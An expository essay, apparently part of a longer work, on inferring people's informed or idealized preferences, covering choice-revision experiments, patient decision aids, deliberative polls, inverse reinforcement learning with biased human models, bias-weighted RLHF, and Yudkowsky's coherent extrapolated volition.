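Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that students may have guessed that consistency was the right answer. The instructions told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, and the "but" hints at a mistake. Experiments that give no hints produce smaller changes. In one by Breig and Feldman, described by Benjamin and colleagues, people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some, without being told of any violation. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency with expected utility theory, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Slovic and Tversky had already noted that the more an experimenter does to make people understand an axiom, the more pressure people may feel to accept it.

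### Informing patients

Medical trials test how missing facts affect choices that matter much more to the people making them. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options and the evidence on their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which of these they care about. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combines 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, who faced 71 different decisions. The comparison groups received usual care, which sometimes included general information.

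Patients who used the aids scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75 percent more likely to choose a treatment that fitted their informed values, though the reviewers are less certain of this result. It comes from only 21 of the trials, and researchers have to decide what counts as a fit between a patient's stated values and a treatment.

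These gains in knowledge seem to have made patients more wary of some treatments and more willing to try others. In the previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that patients with decision aids were about 14 percent less likely to choose major elective surgery, though this result was borderline statistically significant. If 50 in 100 patients would choose an operation after usual care, about 43 would do so after using an aid. Patients with aids were also somewhat less likely to choose prostate cancer screening, but in four small trials they were more likely to start a new diabetes medication.

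Sometimes people learn a good deal and still choose much as they would have anyway. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* combines the results of earlier reviews and suggests that decision aids substantially improved people's knowledge of cancer risks and the benefits of screening. The odds of being screened were 13 percent lower with an aid, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small rise. The results varied a lot between studies, so this average may hide real effects in particular groups.

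Patients who used decision aids regretted their decisions no less than those who had usual care. It is hard to tell from this whether the aids helped people choose better, because the two groups differed in how much they knew. Regret usually requires knowing what one has missed, and a patient who never heard about an alternative to surgery may be quite content with the operation.

People may also have good reasons to ignore what they learn. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study by Zhang and Abaluck, who met with people on Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, and helped them find the cheapest plan for their prescription drugs. Few wanted to switch. Some had let a relative choose their plan, while others were satisfied enough with theirs and worried that the cheaper one would turn out worse in some unexpected way. An economist working only from prices would have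 counted their choice of plan as a mistake, but someone who talked to them might conclude that they were paying a little extra for peace of mind.

### Informing voters

Deliberative polls give citizens information and time to discuss it. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas at one such poll, America in One Room. They read briefing papers with arguments on both sides, discussed five policy areas in small moderated groups, and questioned experts. A comparison group answered the same survey questions but did not attend.

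James Fishkin, who developed the method, and his colleagues found large changes in opinion, mostly toward the center. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats became less favorable to some ambitious spending proposals. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the comparison group, a difference Fishkin and his colleagues attribute to greater civic engagement. This is evidence of a lasting effect, but not evidence that each changed opinion lasted.

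The weekend also did much more than inform people. A Republican who softened on immigration might have learned something about the law, or might have grown fond of an immigrant at the same table, as the man in Shemmer's example grew fond of someone he had hated after they spent two weeks on an island. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. This matters only if meeting people doesn't count as a way of becoming informed about them.

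The political scientist Scott Althaus tried to estimate informed opinion without gathering anyone in a room. He could have surveyed only people who know a lot about politics, but they tend to be richer, older, whiter and more often male than everyone else, so their opinions partly reflect who they are. His method tries to change what the public knows while keeping its membership the same:

1. Take a large survey, such as the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992, that asks people about policies and also tests their knowledge of political facts.
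2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's opinion from their knowledge and from characteristics such as income, age, race, sex and party. Let the effect of knowledge differ between groups, since the same facts may move rich and poor people in opposite directions.
3. Give everyone the highest knowledge score and leave their other characteristics alone.
4. Use the model to predict what each person would now say, and average the predictions.

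A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose half of a town's voters rent and half own their homes, and a survey asks whether they support rent control. Let *K* be knowledge, from 0 to 1, and let *D* be 1 for owners and 0 for renters. The fitted model is:

support = 0.70 − 0.10*K* − 0.10*D* − 0.20*KD*

If renters have an average knowledge score of 0.3 and owners 0.6, the model puts support at 67 percent among renters and 42 percent among owners, or 54.5 percent overall. Setting *K* to 1 for everyone lowers these figures to 60 and 30 percent, so overall support falls to 45 percent and the majority disappears. (Althaus's own models have many more characteristics and use a curve that keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 percent.)

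Althaus found that the public would be more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others if everyone were well informed. Larry Bartels used a similar method on six US presidential elections and estimated that full information would change an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these changes canceled out, as they did in Osnabrück, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

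The method assumes that a person, if informed, would think what informed people of the same type think. In the example, it predicts the opinion of a renter who knows nothing about politics from the opinions of renters who know a lot. But those renters may follow politics because they already had strong views, or they may differ in temperament or in where they get their news. If so, teaching the uninformed renter the same facts would not produce the same opinion. Adding more characteristics to the model helps only with differences that the survey measured. In groups where hardly anyone scores near the top, the prediction also extrapolates beyond most of the data.

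A high score on a political quiz also falls far short of full information. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* describes how political scientists came to understand people's interests as their fully informed preferences. It quotes Jane Mansbridge, who includes in being fully informed what people would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice". Someone can know which party controls the House of Representatives without having lived under two different health care systems. The quiz score may still be a useful sign of who knows more about policy, but the model cannot predict the opinions of people with experiences that nobody in the survey has had.

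### Whether the new choice is better

All these studies bring people only partway to their idealized selves, which can make their choices worse even by the standard of a full-information account. Suppose a woman with a bad knee thinks that surgery has a 90 percent chance of relieving her pain and a 20 percent chance of serious complications. The true figures are 70 and 5 percent. Her two errors roughly cancel, and she chooses surgery, as she would if she knew both true figures. A leaflet that corrected only the first error would leave her better informed but might lead her to refuse surgery.

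Benjamin and colleagues recognize this problem and compare it to the economic theory of the second best, which holds that removing one of several distortions need not improve the overall result. They checked whether students' choices moved in one direction and then back again as they reconsidered, and found no sign of this within a session. This gives some reassurance that another round of questions would not reverse the students' choices, but it is little evidence of what they would choose after years of experience with retirement.

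Benjamin and colleagues suggest a longer study to test whether people keep to their revised choices in real life. If they did, that would show that the revision was more than an attempt to please the experimenter. But people can also keep to preferences they formed because of a persuasive argument or a pleasant weekend.

We need a standard from outside the study to call a new choice better. Sometimes everyone already accepts one. If Ron switches to medication A and recovers from pneumonia, we can say that the information helped him, because he wanted to recover all along. Consistency doesn't settle which gambles to choose, just as it didn't settle the price of the mug. A person who prefers gambles 1 and 4 can become consistent by switching from gamble 4 to gamble 3, as Savage did, or from gamble 1 to gamble 2. An experimenter can record which switch people make, but whether they are right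 to give up the certainty of gamble 1 or the larger prize in gamble 4 depends on how much certainty is worth to them, which is what the experimenter was trying to find out.

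## Algorithms that infer preferences by modeling ignorance and bias

An experimenter can ask people to think again, but the designers of a navigation app mostly have records of what their users did. Some AI researchers hope to correct for ignorance and bias using such records. Their main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and a computer searches by trial and error for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for a good route home is hard to write down. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer starts from what people do and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

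Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes recommended using this function were 16 to 24 percent better by the researchers' measure.

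To test a possible reward function, a value learner uses a planner to calculate how likely a person with that reward function would be to do what the observed person did. A perfect planner is too strict, because a single mistake, such as a missed exit, would rule out every sensible reward function. Most researchers instead assume noisy rationality, meaning that people usually choose the better option but make random mistakes. The standard softmax rule makes an action's probability proportional to *e*^(*α* × *EU*), where *EU* is the action's expected utility and *α* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1, the person picks it 50 percent of the time when *α* is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, and over 99 percent when it is 5.

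A bias pushes choices in the same direction every time, so it doesn't cancel out over many choices as random mistakes tend to. If someone smokes every day but wishes they could quit and regrets each cigarette, an algorithm that allows only for random mistakes will infer that they want to smoke, and more data will strengthen that inference. The algorithm will also predict the person's behavior very well, so checking its predictions won't reveal the error.

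### A model of ignorance and temptation

The smoker is an example from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, who proposed building people's systematic mistakes into the planner. Their model describes a person by five things:

- A utility function, *U*, says how much each outcome is worth to them.
- A belief distribution, *p*(*s*), gives the probability they assign to each possible state of the world, *s*. They update it by Bayes' rule when they observe something new.
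- A discount rate, *k*, shrinks future rewards. A reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value.
- The noise parameter, *α*, works as in the softmax rule.
- A type says whether they discount the future at all and, if so, whether they plan naively or with sophistication.

Naive planners assume that their future selves will weigh the options as they do now. Sophisticated planners know that a reward will tempt them more when it is close, so they correctly predict their later choices and plan around them.

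The learner considers a large grid of possible people, each with a different combination of values for these five things. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible person by the probability that such a person would have acted as the observed person did, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the posterior probabilities, which measure how plausible each combination of wants, beliefs and biases is given the behavior.

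Inferring wants and beliefs together matters because either can explain the same act. Suppose a woman walks to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, passing up a café that is worth 3 to her. Ignoring noise, the value she places on noodles multiplied by her confidence that the shop was open must have been more than 3. If noodles are worth 4 to her, she must have been over 75 percent sure. If they are worth 10, just over 30 percent would have been enough. We can't tell from her walk which is true, but we can rule out that she both cared little about noodles and doubted the shop was open.

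### A preference that reverses

The discount factor in this model can make a person's preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose someone with *k* = 1 can have a reward of 5 at step 3 or a reward of 8 at step 5:

| When the person compares them | Reward of 5 | Reward of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 5/(1 + 3) = 1.25 | 8/(1 + 5) = 1.33 |
| Step 1 | 5/(1 + 2) = 1.67 | 8/(1 + 4) = 1.60 |
| Step 3 | 5/(1 + 0) = 5 | 8/(1 + 2) = 2.67 |

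At step 0 they plan to wait for the larger reward. By step 1 they prefer the smaller one, and at step 3 it seems almost twice as good. Someone who discounted each step by the same percentage would never switch like this, because the two extra steps would always reduce the larger reward's value by the same fraction.

Suppose two learners are given many of this person's choices at step 3, along with the correct value of *α*, which is 1. The difference in discounted value is 5 − 2.67 = 2.33, so by the softmax rule the person takes the smaller reward 91 percent of the time. A bias-blind learner, which assumes no discounting, infers that the smaller reward is worth 2.33 more than the larger one, when it is actually worth 3 less.

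A bias-aware learner that knows *k* is 1 can find the right answer if it also sees what the person chooses when they have to commit themselves at step 0. They pick the larger reward then about 52 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.083. If *x* is the value of the smaller reward and *y* the value of the larger one, the learner has two equations:

*x* − *y*/3 = 2.33

*y*/6 − *x*/4 = 0.083

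The solution is *x* = 5 and *y* = 8. Given equal numbers of both kinds of choice, the learner that ignores bias would treat the conflict between them as noise and still rate the smaller reward about 0.8 higher.

The bias-aware learner did well partly because it already knew *k* and *α*. If it had seen only the choices at step 3, it could not have told this person from one who doesn't discount and simply likes the smaller reward more. (Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behavior can't determine both their planner and their reward function.)

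### Donuts and the vegetarian café

Evans and his colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated people looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a donut can be very tempting from nearby even if it is worth less overall.

Alice takes the shortest route to the café and stops at a donut store on the way. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. The learner infers that Alice either chooses very noisily or plans naively. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut store as she passed it. Beth avoids the donut store by taking a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated planner with similar tastes would.

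In the hardest test, the same person chose lunch three times, eating donuts twice and going to the café once. A learner that ignores temptation infers that this person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because they took the long way round the one time they ate there. This probability was higher when the learner started with a lower prior probability that choices were very noisy.

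When 50 human judges saw the same three lunches, 27 of them (54 percent) also inferred a preference for the café, too few to rule out an even split. This figure isn't directly comparable to 0.59, which is one learner's confidence rather than a share of judges. Both results still differ sharply from what we would infer by assuming that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

Two other experiments give better evidence that the model describes how people reason. In one, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the other, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the learner's three most plausible explanations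 matched theirs.

Agreement with human judges shows that the learner's inferences match our everyday ideas about temptation, but those ideas may be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and his colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### From inferred wants to corrected choices

A system that pursued the utilities the learner inferred, but used its own more accurate beliefs, would be making a full-information correction. This is the correction Yudkowsky described for the thirsty person with the glass of bleach.

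The system can replace the other parts of the model too. Setting *k* to 0 makes the modeled person care equally about rewards at every time, which Sidgwick thought rationality required. Making the modeled person always choose the option with the highest expected utility removes careless slips. Each change is a step in an idealization procedure, and a programmer can make one without the others.

The system still needs to know the person's real biases to predict what they will do. If Alice didn't discount, she would take the shortest route and walk past the donut shop, but the actual Alice would go in, just as the angry squash player would hit her opponent if she went over to shake hands. A good advisor would use the corrected utilities to decide that Alice should eat at the café, and use her actual discounting to work out that she should take Beth's route.

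Setting *k* to 0 is more controversial than replacing a false belief about bleach, because it treats Alice's plan as what she values and her choice at the donut counter as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel noted that some people would trust the later choice instead, and the inference doesn't show which is right. The correction also can't give anyone new tastes. If Sobel has never eaten pineapple or anything like it, the learner can't infer from his behavior how much he would enjoy it, and must rely on its initial assumptions.

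### When the model of the person is wrong

A model of a person is misspecified if none of the people it can describe matches the real person. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans explain how misspecification leads a learning algorithm to infer the wrong values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like going for walks. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an algorithm with no model of forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting them.

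They also simulate a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task at once or not at all. After six days of delay, a learner that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, this learner attributes her choices mostly to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, as in Evans and colleagues' model, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

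Accurate predictions may not reveal errors in inferred preferences. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that infers they enjoy boring work will predict their actions correctly 99 percent of the time. An algorithm that correctly infers the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong could easily do worse, so a programmer who cared only about accuracy would keep the first one.

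Misjudging which options a person had can be just as misleading. If a shopper buys peanuts because the store has sold out of everything else, a learner without this information will infer that they prefer peanuts even to their favorite snacks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the learner takes the person's choice for the worst one available and moves its estimate toward the opposite of their true reward function.

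Knowing about a person's bias can matter more for inferring their preferences than whether they have one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. Some kinds made their rewards harder to infer and others made them easier to infer, but wrongly assuming that the people were noisily rational harmed inference far more than any of these differences. For example, a shortsighted person may take a small reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

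Researchers have continued to add biases to their models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models limited attention in a driving task with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The standard learner used for comparison could explain the same driving only by adjusting a bonus for visiting the ice.

### How much a small error matters

No model of human behavior will ever be perfect, so value learners are useful only if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that this can fail. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. However, their proof requires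 this person to deviate slightly from the model at exactly the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

They then proved a more encouraging result under an extra condition, which roughly requires that a person who already prefers an option never switches away from it because it becomes more rewarding. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the model and the person's real behavior. Halving that difference therefore halves the upper limit on the expected squared error.

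Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to land a spacecraft in a computer game. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. A learning algorithm that assumed nearly perfect play incorrectly inferred where they were trying to land, and its estimates improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

These results assume that perfect knowledge of how a person behaves would identify a single reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. For all three standard models of behavior, an arbitrarily small mistake about either how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to can produce an error half the maximum possible size.

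Suppose, for example, that a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step they have to wait. If their reward function adds 9 when they enter a room and subtracts 10 when they leave a step later, the visit is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The reward and penalty never affect what the person does, so no amount of observation can reveal whether they exist or how large they are. But a learner that mistakenly uses a multiplier of 0.91 would value the visit at −0.1, or at −100,000 if the reward and penalty were 9 million and 10 million.

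Real people probably don't have enormous hidden rewards that happen to cancel out, so the worst case may be rare. But a learner can rule it out only by assuming something about what people value.

Ambiguity is a particular problem for correcting temptation. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to hyperbolic discounters, including naive and sophisticated planners. Even with unlimited data, a system may be unable to infer their reward functions precisely enough to determine what they should do under a different form of discounting, as it must when it sets *k* to 0. The example with rewards of 5 and 8 avoided this problem because the learner knew there were only two rewards and when each would arrive.

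Two papers are more reassuring about small errors. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner that isn't sure how noisy people are should slightly underestimate their rationality, especially when it has little data. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a person's behavior fits a reward function close to the true one, the learned reward works about as well in new situations as the person would. This is good enough for copying a skilled driver, but correcting people's mistakes requires the learner to do better than the person it observes.

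### Giving less weight to biased answers

AI companies also infer rewards from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and a program fits a reward function to their choices and uses it to train the chatbot. It usually assumes that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

logistic(*β* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*).

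Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and *β* is the rationality parameter, which serves the same purpose as *α* in the softmax rule. Developers typically use one value of *β* for every comparison.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value. A language model first estimates the probability, *D*, that a bias influenced the choice. For instance, many people who read about a woman's activist past say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The program then sets

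*β* = logistic(*c* × (*θ* − *D*)),

where *θ* is the threshold at which it begins to distrust a choice and *c* controls how sharply its trust falls. If *c* is 10 and *θ* is 0.5, a choice with *D* = 0.8 gets a *β* of about 0.05, while one with *D* = 0.2 gets about 0.95. Three suspect choices then have much less influence than a single trusted one.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the human feedback by marking the biased answer as the preferred one in a chosen share of comparisons, and then measured how often the trained model gave the correct answer:

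| Biased choices for each correct one | Fixed *β* = 1 | Adjusted *β* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was right 42.4 percent of the time, so the method improved it even when most of its feedback was wrong. But the gains depended on how well a separate language model could detect the bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed *β* for biases that language model detected more than 85 percent of the time, but at most 1 point higher where it did little better than guessing.

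Horter and colleagues' method is closer to Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to discard suspect choices than to Evans and colleagues' lunch model. When *β* is low, the program learns little from a choice, whereas the lunch model uses Alice's detour into the donut store as evidence of what she wanted. The test questions had correct answers, so the method corrected errors of reasoning, not mistaken preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. That risk would be greater for questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

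A reward function learned from people's choices can be wrong even when most people choose correctly in every comparison, if some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose people compare each pair 100 times. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats B and C only 60 times each. C's faults are obvious next to B, so B beats C 88 times. A has 120 wins and B has 128, counting its 40 wins against A. The standard method therefore gives B the higher reward, though most people preferred A to B. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because when a vote is close, it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the two answers are about equally good or the difference is hard to see.

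Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people's inconsistencies in two datasets of real feedback leaned in particular directions rather than being purely random. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority view on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### People who are still learning

All of these methods assume the person's way of choosing stays the same while the observer watches. But someone new to movies may try westerns, comedies and thrillers before finding out they like thrillers best, so their early choices will be a poor guide to their taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person from their choices alone.

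The first assumption is only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks toward zero over time. Regret is the difference between the enjoyment the person would have had by always making the best choice and the enjoyment they actually had. An observer can then do well simply by predicting that the person's most recent choice is the best one. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on the person's total regret. For example, if someone has a total regret of 100 over 10,000 movies, the observer's loss is at most 101.

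However, the observer may learn nothing else. A person who always watches thrillers might dislike every other genre or enjoy all genres equally, and would have no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function in such cases, however long the observer studies the person's choices.

An observer can learn more about people's preferences when they keep making some mistakes. If a person follows the softmax rule and their estimates of what they enjoy gradually approach the truth, the observer can infer how much more they value one option than another from how often they choose each. For example, if someone watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and *β* is 1, the observer estimates that thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to them than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than westerns. If the person's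 total error after *t* choices grows no faster than the square root of *t*, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error per choice shrinks toward zero.

The guarantee requires the observer to know *β*, and it assumes that the person is discovering tastes they already have. That may be true of someone trying ice creams, but it is less likely to be true of the orphan monk, because working in a kitchen might change what he wants, and his later choices would then reflect his changed tastes.

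## Coherent extrapolated volition and its version for one person

If working in a kitchen would change what the monk wants, we can't learn what he would want afterward from any record of his choices in the monastery. An AI with a good enough model of his mind might predict it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI make predictions of this kind for all of humanity and act on the wishes that people would then share.

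### A question instead of a list of values

Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do if engineers could make it pursue any goal they chose. Engineers who gave it the values they thought best might give it mistaken ones. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, imagines ancient Greeks telling the AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle, leaving later generations to live with the result. People today may be making mistakes just as bad. Yudkowsky also thinks programmers deserve no more say over the future than anyone else.

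He would therefore give the AI a question to answer. It should work out what people would want if they had changed in four ways, which Yudkowsky describes "in poetic terms". His examples show what each change would correct:

- *Knew more.* Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B.
- *Thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see a much simpler way and prefer it.
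- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People form their views partly by dealing with one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

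Yudkowsky intended CEV to be temporary. He calls it an initial dynamic, a program that runs first to find out what people would want to run next. The answer might be another AI, a constitution or nothing, in which case the program should shut itself down.

People who disagree about values might still agree to ask this question. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and both would object to averaging their figures, but they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. The comparison favors CEV, because the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, whereas two people's extrapolated wishes may differ. Yudkowsky accepts this, and argues that until anyone knows the answers, nobody can give everyone else a good reason to extrapolate only one particular person's wishes.

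### Running the model again

Yudkowsky draws a comparison with chess in his comments on the LessWrong post by crazy88 (Chris Williamson) and Luke Muehlhauser, who later published a version under their own names. An engineer can't get a computer to play chess by telling it to make wise and well-informed moves. A rule that identifies winning positions is much more useful, because a program can search for moves that lead to them. For one person, Yudkowsky's procedure starts with the correction he describes for the glass of bleach. The AI models how the person decides, separates their values from their beliefs (if it can), replaces their beliefs with its own and runs the model again. The AI would then run the model for longer, so that the model could consider more arguments, and give it accurate knowledge of itself and perhaps some ways to change itself.

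Yudkowsky uses an example to show why self-knowledge matters. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks he does it out of kindness. Facts about shoes might not change his mind, but if he saw a printout of his own emotions, he might discover that he was bitter toward people who wear green shoes, and drop the campaign.

Crazy88 and the co-author distinguish extrapolating a person from idealizing them. An idealized agent has specified qualities, such as knowing every truth of logic and thinking infinitely fast, regardless of how anyone could come to have them. An extrapolated agent is who the original person would become through particular changes or experiences, and may not be ideal. For example, the monk after a year in a kitchen is an extrapolated self even if he still reasons badly.

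An extrapolated self is less alien to the monk than an idealized one, since he could in principle follow each step that led to it. But he could develop in many directions, so whoever extrapolates him has to deal with path dependence from the start. Yudkowsky's procedure has elements of both idealizing and extrapolating. It replaces all of someone's beliefs at once, which isn't a change a person could live through, but it also has them consider more arguments, which is a process of change. Yudkowsky also suspects that neither idealizing nor extrapolating would be enough, because an accurate model of a human would be too messy to yield a consistent utility function without further work.

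In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. The distance is short for Fred, who would agree at once that he wants box B, but long for ordinary Joe, to whom galaxy Joe's world of mirrors would be hard to explain.

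Yudkowsky would trust our distant future selves more when they object to something than when they recommend it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the AI found people's wishes too spread or muddled to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut down.

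### One person and everyone

Crazy88 and the co-author call the version for one person personal CEV and the version for humanity global CEV. They think an AI might need to work out personal CEV, at least in part, before global CEV. In a variant by Nick Tarleton, the AI would extrapolate each person separately, and the extrapolated people would then negotiate. In Yudkowsky's original proposal, people develop together. After years of arguing with everybody else, the monk might want something different from what he would want after years of private study, even on a question that concerns only his own life.

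For Yudkowsky, agreement among people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, not only on how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might override a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. If nearly everyone wanted not to be turned into paperclips by an AI, but people disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

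*What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the corresponding hypothesis for one person, that any given human's values would converge to a single utility function if the person had the right time and resources for reflection. Carlsmith's example of an altruist who ends up generous or selfish depending on when she reads a certain novel is a reason to doubt this.

An AI might be able to help people whose preferences never become consistent. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences. But the AI could offer all three and see which the person picks, predict which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If their request depended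 too much on how someone explained the circularity, the AI could use one of the simpler methods instead.

These methods may recommend different pizzas. This would be a serious problem for a definition of what is good for the person, but someone who is only trying to help can use any of them and do reasonably well.

### A parliament of possible selves

Crazy88 and the co-author also defend personal CEV as a method that only has to be accurate enough to lead to a good future. They test it against Sobel's four objections to ideal advisors, using a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this model, an AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes.

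The parliament gives an answer to Sobel's objection that a person has too many idealized selves, who disagree. Suppose the monk's parliament has three members, who must decide whether he should leave the monastery and whether he should give away an inheritance. The table gives the value to each member of a yes on each question, compared with a no:

| | Leave the monastery | Give away the inheritance |
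|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −10 | −1 |
| Member 2 | +2 | +8 |
| Member 3 | +2 | −2 |

If the members vote without trading votes, the monk leaves and keeps the money. But Member 1 can offer to vote for giving the money away if Member 2 votes for staying. If Member 2 accepts, Member 1's total rises from −10 to −1 and Member 2's from 2 to 8. Each can see that the trade is worthwhile without comparing their scores with anyone else's.

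However, Member 3's total falls from 2 to −2. Whether the trade is good for the monk overall depends on how this loss compares with the other members' gains, and Pettigrew's average had the same problem of scales. A commenter on the post asks why a parliament should solve this problem within one person when nobody thinks it solves it between people. Crazy88 and the co-author concede that the parliament may not work as an account of what value is, but say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. That seems reasonable, especially if parliaments with different members reached similar decisions.

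Sobel's second and third objections, that the amnesia model's advisor might judge the lives unfairly or go insane, don't apply directly to the parliament, because no member has to live more than one life. But this means no member has the experience to compare all the lives, so a former cook may misjudge life in the monastery. If most of the monk's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". If the simulations have to be very accurate, the AI may create beings with moral claims of their own.

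Yudkowsky would rather have the corrected model judge abstract descriptions of the lives than have anyone live them, and the model would not need to forget anything. He also denies that the right judgment of a life is always the one a person would make after living it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea. An AI might correctly predict this craving, but he doesn't think that would be a reason to give him heroin. He thinks the AI should judge possible futures by the values he has now, including what he now thinks about gaining new desires and satisfying them.

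This seems right about heroin, and it doesn't rule out every new taste. David, who has never listened to music, may already like the idea of discovering new pleasures, so the model could still recommend the festival. But the test depends heavily on a person's present outlook. If the monk regards all worldly pleasures as temptations, he might put a love of cooking in the same category as a craving for heroin.

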